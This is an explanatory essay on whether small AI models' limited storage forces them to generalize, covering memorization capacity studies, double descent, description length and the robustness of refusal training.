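# Does limited capacity force small AI models to generalize, and does it make their safety training more robust?

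## The claim that small models must generalize

A neural network is a large formula full of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer sets by working through examples. A model's size is its number of parameters. Each parameter can hold only so much information, so a small network cannot keep a record of every example in its training data. Some researchers are hopeful about this limit because they think a model that cannot store every example has to learn what the examples have in common. If they are right, small models should be poor at trivia but good at handling situations that their training never covered. The same reasoning could apply to safety training, in which developers train models to decline dangerous requests. A small model without room for a long list of such requests might have to learn the principle behind the list.

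The idea is older than today's chatbots. *Latent learning* (2025) cites work from 1999 for the view that compression is at least an important part of intelligence, and notes that researchers often use this view to explain why language models can handle text that is new to them.

### Storing cases and knowing a rule

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model is given a very large body of text, mostly from the internet, and repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). After each prediction, the training program shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, for instance to turn a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions. Safety training is fine-tuning meant to make the model decline harmful requests and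 otherwise behave well.

A model generalizes when it behaves correctly on examples that researchers kept out of its training data. Memorization is the information a model holds about particular training examples beyond what it could infer from the general pattern of the data. A model overfits when it follows the accidents of its training data, such as noise and mislabelled examples, so closely that it does worse on new cases. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) opens with a boast attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann that he could fit an elephant with four parameters and make its trunk wiggle with a fifth.

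Multiplication shows why memorization and generalization are easy to confuse. There are 10,000 products of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Suppose two learners study 8,000 of them. One memorizes a table of answers, and the other learns long multiplication. Both get all 8,000 right, so testing them on those products can't show which one memorized. Testing them on the 2,000 they haven't studied can. If 47 × 83 is one of those, the table has no entry for it, but long multiplication still gives 3,901.

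The table and long multiplication also differ in how much storage they need. A product below 10,000 takes up to 14 bits to write down (a bit is one yes-or-no choice), so the table needs up to 112,000 bits. Long multiplication needs the hundred products of single digits plus a short procedure for carrying and adding. If the range extends to 999, a full table grows to a million entries of up to 20 bits each while the procedure barely changes, so the rule saves more storage as the number of cases grows.

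This central part of the claim is sound, but it doesn't show that small models must generalize. A learner with 50,000 bits, too few for the table, could use long multiplication. It could also store about 3,500 products and fail on the rest, or round both numbers to the nearest ten, which would get the size of the answer roughly right but the answer itself usually wrong. The limit rules out storing the full table, but it doesn't ensure that the learner uses the intended method. Compression also doesn't always involve a rule. Princeton's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* gives the example of a phone photo that shrinks from about 25 megabytes to 3 with no visible loss. The file is smaller because it drops detail, and it contains no rule for producing the next photo.

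Freeborn trained a network that falls somewhere between the table and the method. It had 697 parameters, and its training data were 262,144 points sampled from a region around a hilly landscape defined by a short formula. With some 376 points for every parameter, the network could not store them all. It did learn the general shape of the landscape and generalized between its training points, but it approximated that shape with flat facets and never learned the formula. Because the formula contains a wave that repeats forever and the network has a finite number of facets, the network's output must diverge from the formula somewhere beyond the sampled region.

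Some facts follow no rule that a model could learn instead of memorizing them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) looks at facts that can't be derived from other facts, such as the year an organisation was founded. Common sense narrows the year to roughly the last 500, which leaves about 9 bits per fact. Ten thousand founding years therefore take about 90,000 bits to store, however well the model reasons. When a model runs out of room for such facts, it has gaps in its knowledge.

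### Karpathy's cognitive core

The best-known recent version of the claim comes from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and early member of OpenAI, in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Patel had remarked that young children forget almost everything yet learn languages easily, whereas language models can recite Wikipedia but are slow to pick up abstract concepts. Karpathy saw some truth in this. He said people are bad at memorizing, so "we're forced to find patterns in a more general sense". A language model can reproduce a string of random characters after training on it once or twice, which no person could do, and Karpathy suspects that what the model has memorized distracts it.

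In his account, pretraining has two unrelated effects. It fills the network with knowledge, and it builds the circuits that solve problems. He wants to remove most of the knowledge and keep the circuits, which he calls the "cognitive core". He guessed that a very good core might need only a billion parameters, and that in 20 years people could have a productive conversation with a model of that size. The model would detect when it lacked the answer to a factual question and look it up. He accepted that the core would still need some basic knowledge, because a model that looks up everything cannot reason internally.

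This argument combines the claim that a shortage of memory pushes a learner towards general patterns with the claim that having a lot of knowledge gets in a learner's way. Neither means that shrinking a model makes it think better, and Karpathy does not propose to reach the core by shrinking alone. He told Patel that models are big because the internet is mostly garbage and compressing it is largely "memory work". His remedy is better data, which existing models would help select. The core would probably learn from a much larger model, a technique called distillation. In an earlier post that Willison quoted on his blog, Karpathy wrote that models have to get larger before they can get smaller, for the same reason.

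The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, accepts that small models are cheaper to run but rejects most of the rest of the argument for them. "I don't buy that knowledge tends to get in the way," Mowshowitz writes, adding that if it does, the problem is how the learner handles it. Someone equally clever who knew far less would, in Mowshowitz's view, be "kind of dumb" in practice. Mowshowitz also doubts the comparison with children, because adults can learn harder things, children put in enormous amounts of time, and evolution has prepared children for language in particular. Mowshowitz predicts that the cognitive core hypothesis is wrong and that a billion parameters will not be enough, except for simple jobs on a phone.

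One of Karpathy's own examples illustrates his disagreement with Mowshowitz. While Karpathy was writing a small training program, the coding models he tried kept trying to use a standard component that he had deliberately replaced with his own, because they had memorized the usual approach. Mowshowitz has noticed the same behavior, but he thinks defaulting to the standard component was reasonable and the failure was that instructions to the contrary did not override the default. If Karpathy is right, removing the memory helps, but if Mowshowitz is right, it would remove something useful without fixing the fault.

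In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke adds two reasons to doubt the claim. First, people learn reasoning techniques from concrete examples, and the techniques may not survive without them. Second, broad concepts may themselves take up capacity. Goedecke cites interpretability research by Anthropic in which a question about dogs activated only a "dog" pattern in a small model, while a larger model also had recognisable patterns for "animal" and "pet". In that example the smaller model generalized less, which counts against the claim. Gwern (2024) speculates in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that networks with parameters to spare are instead the route to true generalization.

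Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, have since tested part of Karpathy's idea with a model of 3 billion parameters. It scored 94.3 on AIME26, a mathematics competition, against 94.2 for DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters. It also passed 123 of 128 first attempts at problems from recent programming contests, so it was not just repeating familiar solutions. On GPQA-Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions that rely heavily on knowledge, it scored 70.2, against 91.9 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Xu and colleagues conclude that checkable reasoning compresses into a compact core but broad knowledge does not.

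For mathematics and programming, this is close to what Karpathy described, and it came far sooner than 20 years. It shows that 3 billion parameters are enough for good reasoning in these fields, but it is weak evidence that small size *causes* good reasoning. SmolLM3, which also has 3 billion parameters, scored 41.0 on the same mathematics competition. The two models differ in their training. VibeThinker-3B learned from worked solutions by stronger models and then practised on problems whose answers a program could check.

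### Small compared with what?

There is no agreed cut-off for a small language model, though Quanta Magazine reported that the new small models have at most around 10 billion parameters. For the argument about storage, the number of parameters matters less than how much a model can store relative to the amount of information in its training data. Freeborn's network, with 697 parameters, was small for its quarter of a million training points but would have had ample capacity for twenty.

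Even large models are small by that standard. Patel calculated that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, has about 0.07 bits of parameter storage per training token. Mowshowitz thinks this figure overstates the pressure to compress, because most tokens carry little information or nothing new. That correction is fair, and it means that a model's size and token count aren't enough to determine how much pressure it is under. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, applies the storage argument to GPT-4, a very large model for its time. In an interview transcribed by the Singju Post, he said that GPT-4 has perhaps a trillion connections and thousands of times more knowledge than any person, so it has to compress what it knows, and to do that it has to see analogies. For example, he said GPT-4 could explain that a compost heap and an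 atom bomb are both chain reactions.

Changing the amount of training data also changes the ratio. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) surveys experiments on diffusion models, which generate images. These models reproduce their training images when the training set is small enough and produce new ones when it is larger. Experiments on language and arithmetic range from networks of about 1,500 parameters that learn sums to language models with tens of billions. Results at one end of that range may not hold at the other, and each result depends on both the parameter count and the amount of training data.

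### Two predictions for safety training

The storage argument leads to two contradictory predictions about safety. The optimistic one treats harmful requests like multiplication problems. There are endlessly many ways to ask for help with a poisoning, and a model without room to store each one would have to learn what they have in common. The resulting broad rule would also cover requests that no trainer thought of.

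The pessimistic prediction also starts from limited capacity. The rule that fits the training examples and uses the least capacity may be crude, such as refusing whenever the word "poison" appears. A model with that rule refuses to help someone whose dog has eaten rat poison, but helps with harmful requests that avoid the word. Later training may also erase the rule easily, because a model with no spare capacity can learn something new only by overwriting something it has already learned.

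Both forecasts assume that safety training strains a small model's storage capacity, which is far from obvious. Capacity grows roughly in proportion to parameter count, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.78 bits per parameter in its test networks. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could store about 780 million bits. A verdict of "decline" or "answer" is a single bit, so the verdicts on 100,000 training requests would take at most 100,000 bits. They would fit even if pretraining had left only a thousandth of the capacity free. A model far too small to store the internet may therefore still have room to memorize its safety data, in which case limited capacity would not force it to learn a general rule.

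People in this debate use "robust" to mean three different things. Suppose developers have trained a model to decline requests for help with poisons. The model may be robust on new requests, so that it also declines a question about a toxin that never appeared in its safety training, and still answers the dog owner. It may be robust against hostile prompts, so that it still declines when someone disguises the request as a scene in a novel or spells it in code. Or it may be robust after later training, so that it still declines after a company fine-tunes it, with no bad intent, on customer service records.

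Safety training can succeed in one sense and fail in another. A model could recognise every honestly worded request for a poison and still comply when the request is presented as part of a novel. It could also refuse every disguised request, then lose that behaviour after a short round of fine-tuning. Karpathy recalled being amazed when he first read that a little fine-tuning on conversations turned a text predictor into an assistant with its knowledge intact. If so little training can change how a model answers, a little more might undo the change, whether the model learned a broad rule or a crude one.

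## How much a model can store, and what happens when the data exceed it

The argument about small models depends on whether their training data exceed what they can store. File size gives only an upper limit on that capacity. A model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each fills 16 gigabytes, but training does not use all of those bits, and much of what the parameters hold is grammar or arithmetic that belongs to no particular example. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that models built like OpenAI's GPT series can hold about 3.6 bits of information per parameter about the particular texts they were trained on.

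### Counting memorization in bits

The method relies on a link between prediction and compression. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. If it gives probability p to the token that follows, a compression program that uses the model can record that token in about −log₂ p bits. That is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 3 bits for 1/8 and about 10 bits for 1/1000. The total for a whole text is the text's code length under the model. Statisticians call this total the negative log-likelihood, and pretraining consists of reducing it.

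A model can encode training data in few bits without having memorized it. Suppose the training data contain the lines "locker code 4071" and "47 × 83 = 3901", and that after training a model gives the final number in each line a probability of one half. Each number then takes 1 bit to encode. A model that had never seen the locker code would need about 13 bits to encode it, because it could only guess, so the trained model must have memorized about 12 bits about it. The same 1-bit encoding doesn't prove that the model memorized the product, because a model that can multiply would predict 3901 without ever having seen the line.

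To tell the two apart, Morris and colleagues bring in a reference model, which stands for everything one could know about such data in general. They define unintended memorization as

H(X | reference) − H(X | reference and trained model)

Here X is the training data, and H(X | …) is the number of bits needed to write X down for a reader who already has whatever comes after the bar. The locker code takes 13 bits if the reader has only the reference and 1 bit if the reader also has the trained model, so the difference is 12 bits. The product takes only about 1 bit with a reference that can multiply, so the difference is zero and the model's success counts as generalization.

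Strictly, H for a single dataset is the length of its shortest possible description, which no program can compute in general. The team used code lengths instead, and for the second term they took the shorter of the two models' codes. In practice, a model's memorization of a text is the number of bits by which its code for the text is shorter than the reference model's, or zero if it isn't shorter.

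The result therefore depends on the reference. If the reference could not multiply, the same calculation would give 12 bits of memorization for the product too. English has no perfect reference, since nobody knows the true probability of every sentence.

### Storing random strings

Random data avoid this difficulty because studying some strings does not help predict others. Morris and colleagues generated strings of 64 tokens, drawing each token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits to encode, so a string contains 704 bits. The reference is the known random process that generated the strings. If a trained model can encode a string in fewer than 704 bits, it must have memorized the difference.

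The team trained GPT-style transformers (the type of network behind nearly all language models) with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters on sets of these strings. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which changed both the starting parameters and the strings. The models memorized nearly all of the small sets, so the number of stored bits at first grew with the dataset. It then levelled off at roughly 3.6 bits per parameter, so larger models could store proportionally more. At that rate, a model with a million parameters holds about 5,100 of the strings.

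This measures what the model stored during training, so it is a lower bound on what its parameters could hold. Doubling the memory for each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised average capacity by only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

A model trained on random strings can still learn a general skill, which is how to memorize. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained networks on 100,000 random strings of 100 bits, then replaced all the strings with new ones partway through training. Accuracy fell to chance, as it must on unseen random strings, but the networks memorized the new set much faster than the first. Their largest one-layer network, with 57 million parameters, memorized some of the new strings after a single exposure.

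Part of the explanation is that the attention layers, which gather information from earlier in a sequence, had learned to produce a distinctive summary of any incoming string, while the remaining layers stored the continuations. When Nguyen and colleagues put the old storage layers back into a network that had forgotten the first set of strings, the network recovered some of those strings. These findings don't undermine the capacity measurement, because skill at memorizing does not help a model guess a string it has never seen. But they do mean that random data remove generalization only for the content of the strings.

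### From 3.6 bits to a real model

The smallest of Meta's original Llama 3 models has 8 billion parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Its training text of 15 trillion tokens takes up roughly 60 terabytes at about 4 bytes per token, about 17,000 times the model's capacity. The model therefore has about 0.002 bits of capacity per token. Patel's figure of 0.07 bits per token for the 70-billion-parameter version counted nearly all 16 bits of each parameter as capacity; at 3.6 bits, the figure drops below 0.02.

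The size of the raw text overstates the mismatch, as Mowshowitz objected to Patel's figure. But even if the 60 terabytes shrank tenfold, they would still be more than 1,600 times the model's capacity, so a model of this size cannot be a copy of its training data.

A model may still have room for most of the facts in the better parts of its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimate that all of English Wikipedia and the English textbooks together contain about 20 billion words but fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. A 7-billion-parameter model could store that much even by their measurement of capacity, which is lower than 3.6 bits per parameter.

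### Why other measurements come out lower

Allen-Zhu and Li invented people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and gender. Excluding the name, these facts contain about 47.6 bits per person. They wrote the facts into short English biographies, trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on them, and counted only the bits of the facts each model stored, not its ability to predict stock phrases such as "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members". When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models at every size stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

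The room a model needs for learning English sentences cannot fully explain the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) used no sentences and still measured 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for datasets of 1,560 facts or more. The facts were random triples of a subject, a relation and an object, in the form "Paris, capital of, France", and the network had to produce the object from the other two. The researchers looked for the smallest network that could get every fact right, tuned the training settings far more thoroughly than earlier studies, and showed each fact up to 40,000 times.

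Basareh and colleagues found that the width a network needed (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside it) grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so its processing layers stayed tiny as the dataset grew. This appears to break the straight-line relation between parameters and capacity, but only when the embedding table, which has a row of adjustable numbers for every entity, is left out. Their largest dataset had 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, or about 700,000 bits, and the processing layers of the network that stored it had 4,617 parameters. Storing everything in those layers would take 150 bits per parameter, more than a 32-bit number can hold. The embedding table made up 99% of the network, and including it returns the figure to about 2.2 bits per parameter.

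At the low end, Nguyen and colleagues measured 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. They counted a string as a full 100 bits once the network predicted 90% of it correctly and as nothing before that, which makes their count looser above the threshold and stricter below it. They also showed some strings far more often than others. In a run, the most common string appeared about 4 million times and the rarest only about 40 times, which was too few for the rare strings to fill the network's capacity. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* reports the lower figure quoted earlier, which comes from the same random-data method as the 3.6 bits but from different networks and training.

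| Study | What the networks had to store | Parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings of tokens | 100,000 to 20 million | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, 1,000 showings per fact | 1 million to 500 million | About 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | The same, 100 showings per fact | 1 million to 500 million | About 1 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random triples | Up to about 320,000 | 2.0 to 2.2 |
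| Nguyen and colleagues | Random bits, some strings far more common than others | Up to 57 million in the one-layer networks | 0.5 to 1 |

Capacity therefore depends on both the model and its training, and there is no universal constant. Basareh and colleagues criticize the 3.6-bit study by Morris and colleagues because, with a fixed number of training steps, each item appears less often as the dataset grows, so a plateau might reflect too little training rather than a limit on storage. The objection is reasonable but probably matters little for the smaller models. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps with 2,048 strings per step, so a million-parameter model that had just reached capacity had been trained on each string about 400,000 times. Poorly chosen training settings could still have made the 3.6-bit figure too low.

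After training, Allen-Zhu and Li rounded their models' 16-bit parameters to 8 bits and lost almost no capacity. When they rounded to 4 bits, capacity fell to 0.7 bits per parameter, even though 4 bits could in principle hold twice the 2 bits per parameter that the models had been storing.

The disagreement hardly matters for the comparison with pretraining data. An 8-billion-parameter model can hold 3.6 gigabytes on the highest estimate and half a gigabyte on the lowest, and its training text is more than 10,000 times larger than either. The disagreement matters much more for a dataset close in size to the model's capacity, because whether the data fit can depend on which estimate is right.

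### When the data no longer fit

Random strings follow no rule, so a network can only memorize them. Nguyen and colleagues found that networks trained on such strings stored them roughly in order of frequency, so networks too small for the whole set reproduced the common strings and failed on the rare ones. The same could happen in the multiplication example, but there a network could learn the rule instead.

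A full model also doesn't reliably keep what its developers value. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with junk, using seven junk tokens for each useful one. When the useful facts appeared 100 times each, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Putting the same special token at the start of every useful passage reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and showing the useful facts 1,000 times each reduced it to a factor of 1.3. The junk competed with the useful facts for room in the model, as Karpathy suspects garbage from the internet does.

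Unlike random strings, real text contains patterns, so a model that cannot store all of it can learn the patterns instead. Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with deduplicated passages of web text, again 64 tokens long. They measured unintended memorization against a reference model with more capacity. It rose with dataset size until it reached roughly the capacity they had measured on random strings, then fell as the dataset grew further.

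Part of the fall comes from the measure itself, which defines memorization as the bits a small model saves over a strong general model, the reference. A small model with a few thousand passages to learn can predict them better than the reference does, but with millions it predicts most of them worse, and the savings disappear. The fall shows that the model holds less about particular passages, but not what it has learned instead.

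In these runs, test loss, which is the average code length on passages the model has never seen, followed a pattern called double descent. In this pattern, the loss first falls as data are added, then rises as the dataset approaches the largest size the model can fit, and then falls again. The second fall began where the information in the dataset passed the model's capacity. A larger model has more capacity, so it reached that point with a larger dataset.

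For their wider analysis, Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters and tested how easily an outsider could tell whether a given passage had been in the training data. This became harder the more the data exceeded the model's capacity. They predict that it is practically impossible to tell for an average passage with today's large language models, because each passage leaves too little trace in the model.

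### Why error peaks when the data just fit

More data can make a model worse, as fitting a straight line to measurements shows. A line has two parameters, its slope and its height. Suppose the true slope is 1, and the only two measurements are close together, at 1.0 and 1.1, with the first reading 0.1 too high and the second 0.1 too low. Exactly one line passes through both points, and its slope is −1. It falls instead of rising because passing through both points means reproducing their small errors exactly. With a single measurement, many lines would fit, and one could choose a fairly flat one that is never wildly wrong. With fifty measurements, no line passes through them all, and the best-fitting line averages out the errors.

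Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, works this out for a linear formula with d parameters and n noisy examples. When n is smaller than d, many parameter settings fit the examples perfectly, and the usual training method, started from zero, finds the one with the smallest values. Its expected error on new cases, beyond the noise that nobody could predict, is approximately

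(1 − n/d) · ‖β‖² + σ² · n/(d − n)

where ‖β‖² is the overall size of the true parameters (the sum of their squares) and σ² is the size of the noise. The first term is the part of the truth that the examples have not yet revealed, and it shrinks steadily. The second is the damage from fitting noise, and it explodes as n approaches d. Once n exceeds d, the error is about σ² · d/(n − d), which falls as data are added.

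Nakkiran plots the case of 1,000 parameters with ‖β‖² = 1 and σ = 0.1. For this case, the formulas give an error that falls from 0.90 with 100 examples to 0.19 with 900, then rises to 1.00 with 990, the same as with no examples. The error then falls to 0.10 with 1,100 examples and 0.01 with 2,000.

Neural networks show the same shape. OpenAI's *Deep double descent* places the peak where models are "barely able to fit the training set", and *Deep Double Descent*, by Yang, Barak and colleagues, reports settings in which training on four times as many examples made a network worse. The peak is less of a danger in practice. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that it is not expected when developers stop training before the network has fitted the noise, and that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size.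 In any case, a model trained on 17,000 times as much text as it can store has far too much data to be near the peak.

### Does the lack of room cause the improvement?

Morris and colleagues suggest, as "one theory", that test loss falls a second time because a model that can no longer store examples one by one has to share information between them to save room, and this sharing is generalization. Their results are consistent with this theory, which is the most precise version of the optimistic claim about small models. The best evidence for it is that the turning point moved with model size. If generalization began at a fixed number of examples, the turning point would have been the same for large and small models.

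However, the factor that sets the position of the peak is not necessarily the one that lowers the error after it. The linear formula's peak also moves with the number of parameters, and its error also falls once the data exceed what it can fit. That error falls because additional examples average out the noise, while the formula stays linear throughout and never switches from a table of cases to a rule. Yang and colleagues also found that a network at the peak can improve by growing, which gives it more room, so limited capacity cannot be the only thing that lowers the error.

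As the dataset in the text experiment grew, the model had less capacity per passage, but the patterns of English also appeared more often and in more combinations, which makes them easier to learn regardless of capacity. An experiment has to vary one of these factors while holding the other constant to separate their effects.

*Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) trained a network of about 30,000 parameters to compress lists of 10,000 numbers into just two numbers and then restore them. Each number in a list was zero 99.9% of the time. When trained on few lists, the network essentially memorized them, giving each list its own direction in the two-dimensional bottleneck, evenly spaced like the corners of a polygon. When trained on many lists, it instead gave directions to five of the 10,000 positions in the list and largely ignored the others.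 Test loss peaked between these two regimes.

Henighan and colleagues suggested two possible triggers for the change to Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who was replicating their work. Either the network can no longer fit all the lists in, or each underlying number has appeared often enough, in different combinations, for the network to pick it out. Jermyn tested the first explanation by strengthening weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small and should make the network run out of room sooner. The change still happened at the same dataset size. When Jermyn varied how often the numbers were nonzero, the change came once each number had appeared about ten times, however large a dataset that required.

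This counts against the idea that limited capacity causes generalization, at least in that network. But the network is one small system, and Jermyn found a less tidy pattern with a wider bottleneck. Weight decay also reduces capacity only indirectly. In another test, Jermyn repeated one list five times in a dataset of 30,000. The network then stored that list and four of the underlying numbers, instead of the usual five numbers. Memories and general features did compete for the same capacity, as Karpathy's argument assumes, but here the network stored the repeated example in place of a general feature.

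Morris and colleagues have softened one of their claims. In their 2025 abstract, they wrote that "grokking" begins when capacity fills. Grokking is success on unseen cases that arrives long after a model has fitted its training cases, so the term describes a single model over a long training run. Their experiment compared separate models, each trained on a dataset of a different size. They dropped the term from the abstract of the July 2026 version, retitled *How much can language models memorize?*, which is in the *Oral 6A LLMs* session at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The new abstract keeps the 3.6-bit figure and the observation that memorization falls as models begin to generalize. This wording fits the evidence better because it describes when the change happens without claiming a cause.

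The most direct evidence that networks can save space by using patterns comes from Basareh and colleagues, who tested facts with a built-in regularity as well as random triples. In one dataset, every relation ran both ways, so if A was the sibling of B, then B was the sibling of A. A network that learns this rule needs to store only half of the facts. With 360 facts or more, the patterned datasets needed a smaller network than random ones of the same size, which is possible only if the network used the regularity. But this happened only with thorough tuning. When the researchers adjusted just the learning rate and batch size, as earlier studies had, the patterned facts needed as wide a network as the random ones, and networks that were too small failed to learn them even though the data contained a rule that would have made them fit.

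## Why large models also generalize

Large networks often do well on new cases, which is the main theoretical objection to the claim that limited capacity forces small models to generalize. If networks learned rules because they lacked the capacity to memorize, a large network should memorize its training data and fail on new cases.

### Networks with room to spare

The best-known evidence comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016). The experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The researchers gave each of the 50,000 training images a random label, so a ship might be labeled a frog. No rule connects such labels to the images, yet a network with 1,649,402 parameters learned all 50,000. It scored 9.78% on new images, about what random guessing among ten classes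 would achieve.

The researchers then trained the same kind of network on the correct labels. It again got every training image right, but this time it scored 85.75% on new images. They had switched off weight decay and the other usual techniques for discouraging memorization, so those techniques cannot explain the score.

Fifty thousand labels from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the network could store nearly 6 million bits. That rate comes from a different type of network, but this network fit the random labels, so it had enough capacity. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labels for n examples of d numbers each. For the CIFAR-10 images, that is just over 100,000 parameters.

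Parameter count also did little to determine how well these networks generalized. A plainer network with 1,735,178 parameters also learned all the correct labels, but scored only 52.39% on new images. The better network was convolutional, meaning it looks for the same small patterns in every part of an image. Even before training, its design favoured rules that suit photographs.

The experiment refutes the idea that networks generalize only when they lack the room to memorize their training data, but not the older theory behind it, which Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) set out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. On this theory, if a family of models is too inflexible to fit arbitrary labels, a model's score on enough training data is a reliable guide to its score on new cases of the same kind. This theorem is the rigorous version of the claim about small models. But it gives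 only a sufficient condition, so flexible models may generalize without its guarantee. It is also too weak to justify optimism about small models, because an inflexible model may do equally badly on the training data and on new cases.

### The shortest account of the data

One way to explain why roomy networks learn rules is that training favours short descriptions even when there is space for long ones. The principle of minimum description length gives this idea an exact form. It defines the best account of some data as the one that minimizes

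L(rule) + L(data | rule)

The first term is the number of bits needed to write down the rule. The second is the number needed to record whatever the rule fails to predict.

Addition modulo 113, for example, works like a clock with 113 hours. When a sum reaches 113, one subtracts 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The numbers from 0 to 112 form 12,769 ordered pairs, and each answer takes about 6.8 bits, so a full table takes about 87,000 bits. A learner that uses the fact that order doesn't matter needs to store only 6,441 answers, or about 44,000 bits. The whole rule can be written in a common programming language as "(a + b) % 113", which is 13 characters, or 104 bits. The rule gets every answer right, so no more bits are needed to correct errors.

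The second term becomes important when the data contain errors. Suppose 128 of the answers, about 1%, are wrong. Recording each exception takes 13.6 bits to identify the pair and 6.8 bits for its answer, so all the exceptions take about 2,600 bits. The rule plus its exceptions is still far shorter than the table, and it stays shorter until about a third of the answers are wrong. If every answer is random, there is no rule to find and the table is the shortest account. A preference for short accounts would therefore produce both of Zhang and colleagues' results in networks of the same size.

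A preference for short descriptions is different from a size limit. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network needs about 24,000 parameters to hold the table, so a smaller network has to do something else. A network with 240,000 parameters could hold ten such tables, but it would still learn the rule if its training favoured short descriptions.

Training can favor some solutions over others even if nobody designed it to. When a linear formula has more parameters than it needs to fit its training examples, training that starts from zero finds the solution whose parameters have the smallest overall size, because each step changes the parameters only along the directions of the examples. But smaller parameters don't always generalize better. When Zhang and colleagues fitted such a formula to images of handwritten digits, preprocessing the images cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6% but raised the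 overall size of the parameters from about 220 to 390.

Sterkenburg and colleagues make the more basic objection that the length of a description depends on the language. The rule for modulo 113 is short partly because programming languages have a symbol for remainders. In a language with a one-character name for some scrambled table, that table would count as simpler than the rule. The number of parameters isn't a reliable measure of simplicity either. The curve sin(αx) has only one parameter, but if α has enough digits, the curve can separate any number of suitably placed points into two groups in any way.

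There seems to be no known theorem that connects an individual model's simplicity to its success on new cases, as the older theory does for whole families of models. I think this is a real gap, because to explain why networks would learn the rule for addition, minimum description length needs the further assumption that the patterns worth learning are short in the "language" of neural networks.

### Patterns come before noise

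A more concrete reason for large networks to prefer rules is that they learn general patterns before they memorize exceptions. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) replaced 20% to 80% of the labels in image datasets with random ones. For handwritten digits, they used networks with two layers of 4,096 units, or roughly 20 million parameters. Accuracy on held-out images peaked well before the networks had fitted their training sets, then fell as they fitted the random labels. The networks had therefore learned the general pattern first, even though they had enough capacity to memorize the random labels too.

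*Memorization in deep learning*, a 2024 survey, explains generalization in a way that doesn't depend on limited model size. Each training step combines the corrections from many examples. Correctly labelled pictures of a seven produce similar corrections to the parameters, which add up. Randomly labelled pictures produce conflicting corrections, which largely cancel out. The survey concludes that models learn mostly patterns early in training and do most of their memorizing later.

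When Arpit and colleagues mixed noisy examples in with handwritten digits, they got the best held-out accuracy from networks larger than those they needed for clean data. They suggest that a larger network can store the noisy examples without disturbing what it learned from the rest. But when they randomized labels in CIFAR-10, they found no relation between network size and held-out accuracy.

### When growing a model lowers its error

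Morris and colleagues saw double descent as they added data. It also occurs when researchers keep the data fixed and enlarge the model, as Yang and colleagues showed in 2019 for several kinds of network, including transformers. Test error peaks near the size at which the model can just fit its training data, then falls as the model grows further, even though added parameters make memorization easier.

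*Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) reproduced the curve with image networks of varying width. With clean labels, the peak appeared in the test loss but not in the share of wrong answers. The share of wrong answers peaked only when the researchers corrupted 20% of the labels, which suggests that much of the damage at the peak comes from fitting noise.

Fitting a curve to five noisy measurements shows why more parameters can reduce that damage. Only one polynomial with five parameters passes through all five points, and it may swing wildly between them. With fifty parameters, infinitely many polynomials pass through the points. Some are fairly smooth, and training may produce one of those. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) describes the second descent in terms of compression, since the larger models fit the training data about as well as the smaller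 ones but can be more compressible.

Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, tested how much of the peak in test loss comes from choosing a single fit. They trained image networks of many widths in the ordinary way. At each width, they also used a noisier procedure that favours small parameters to produce many networks, and averaged those networks' predictions. With 20% random labels, the ordinary networks showed the usual peak, but the averaged predictions showed no pronounced peak.

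The contrast was greatest when all the labels were random. Uniform guessing among ten classes gives a loss of 3.3 bits per label. Near the peak, ordinary networks had a mean loss of 12.5 bits because they were confident and wrong, while the averaged predictions of equally large networks had a loss of 3.3. Much of the harm at the peak therefore depends on which of the possible fits training produces, and parameter count alone does not predict it.

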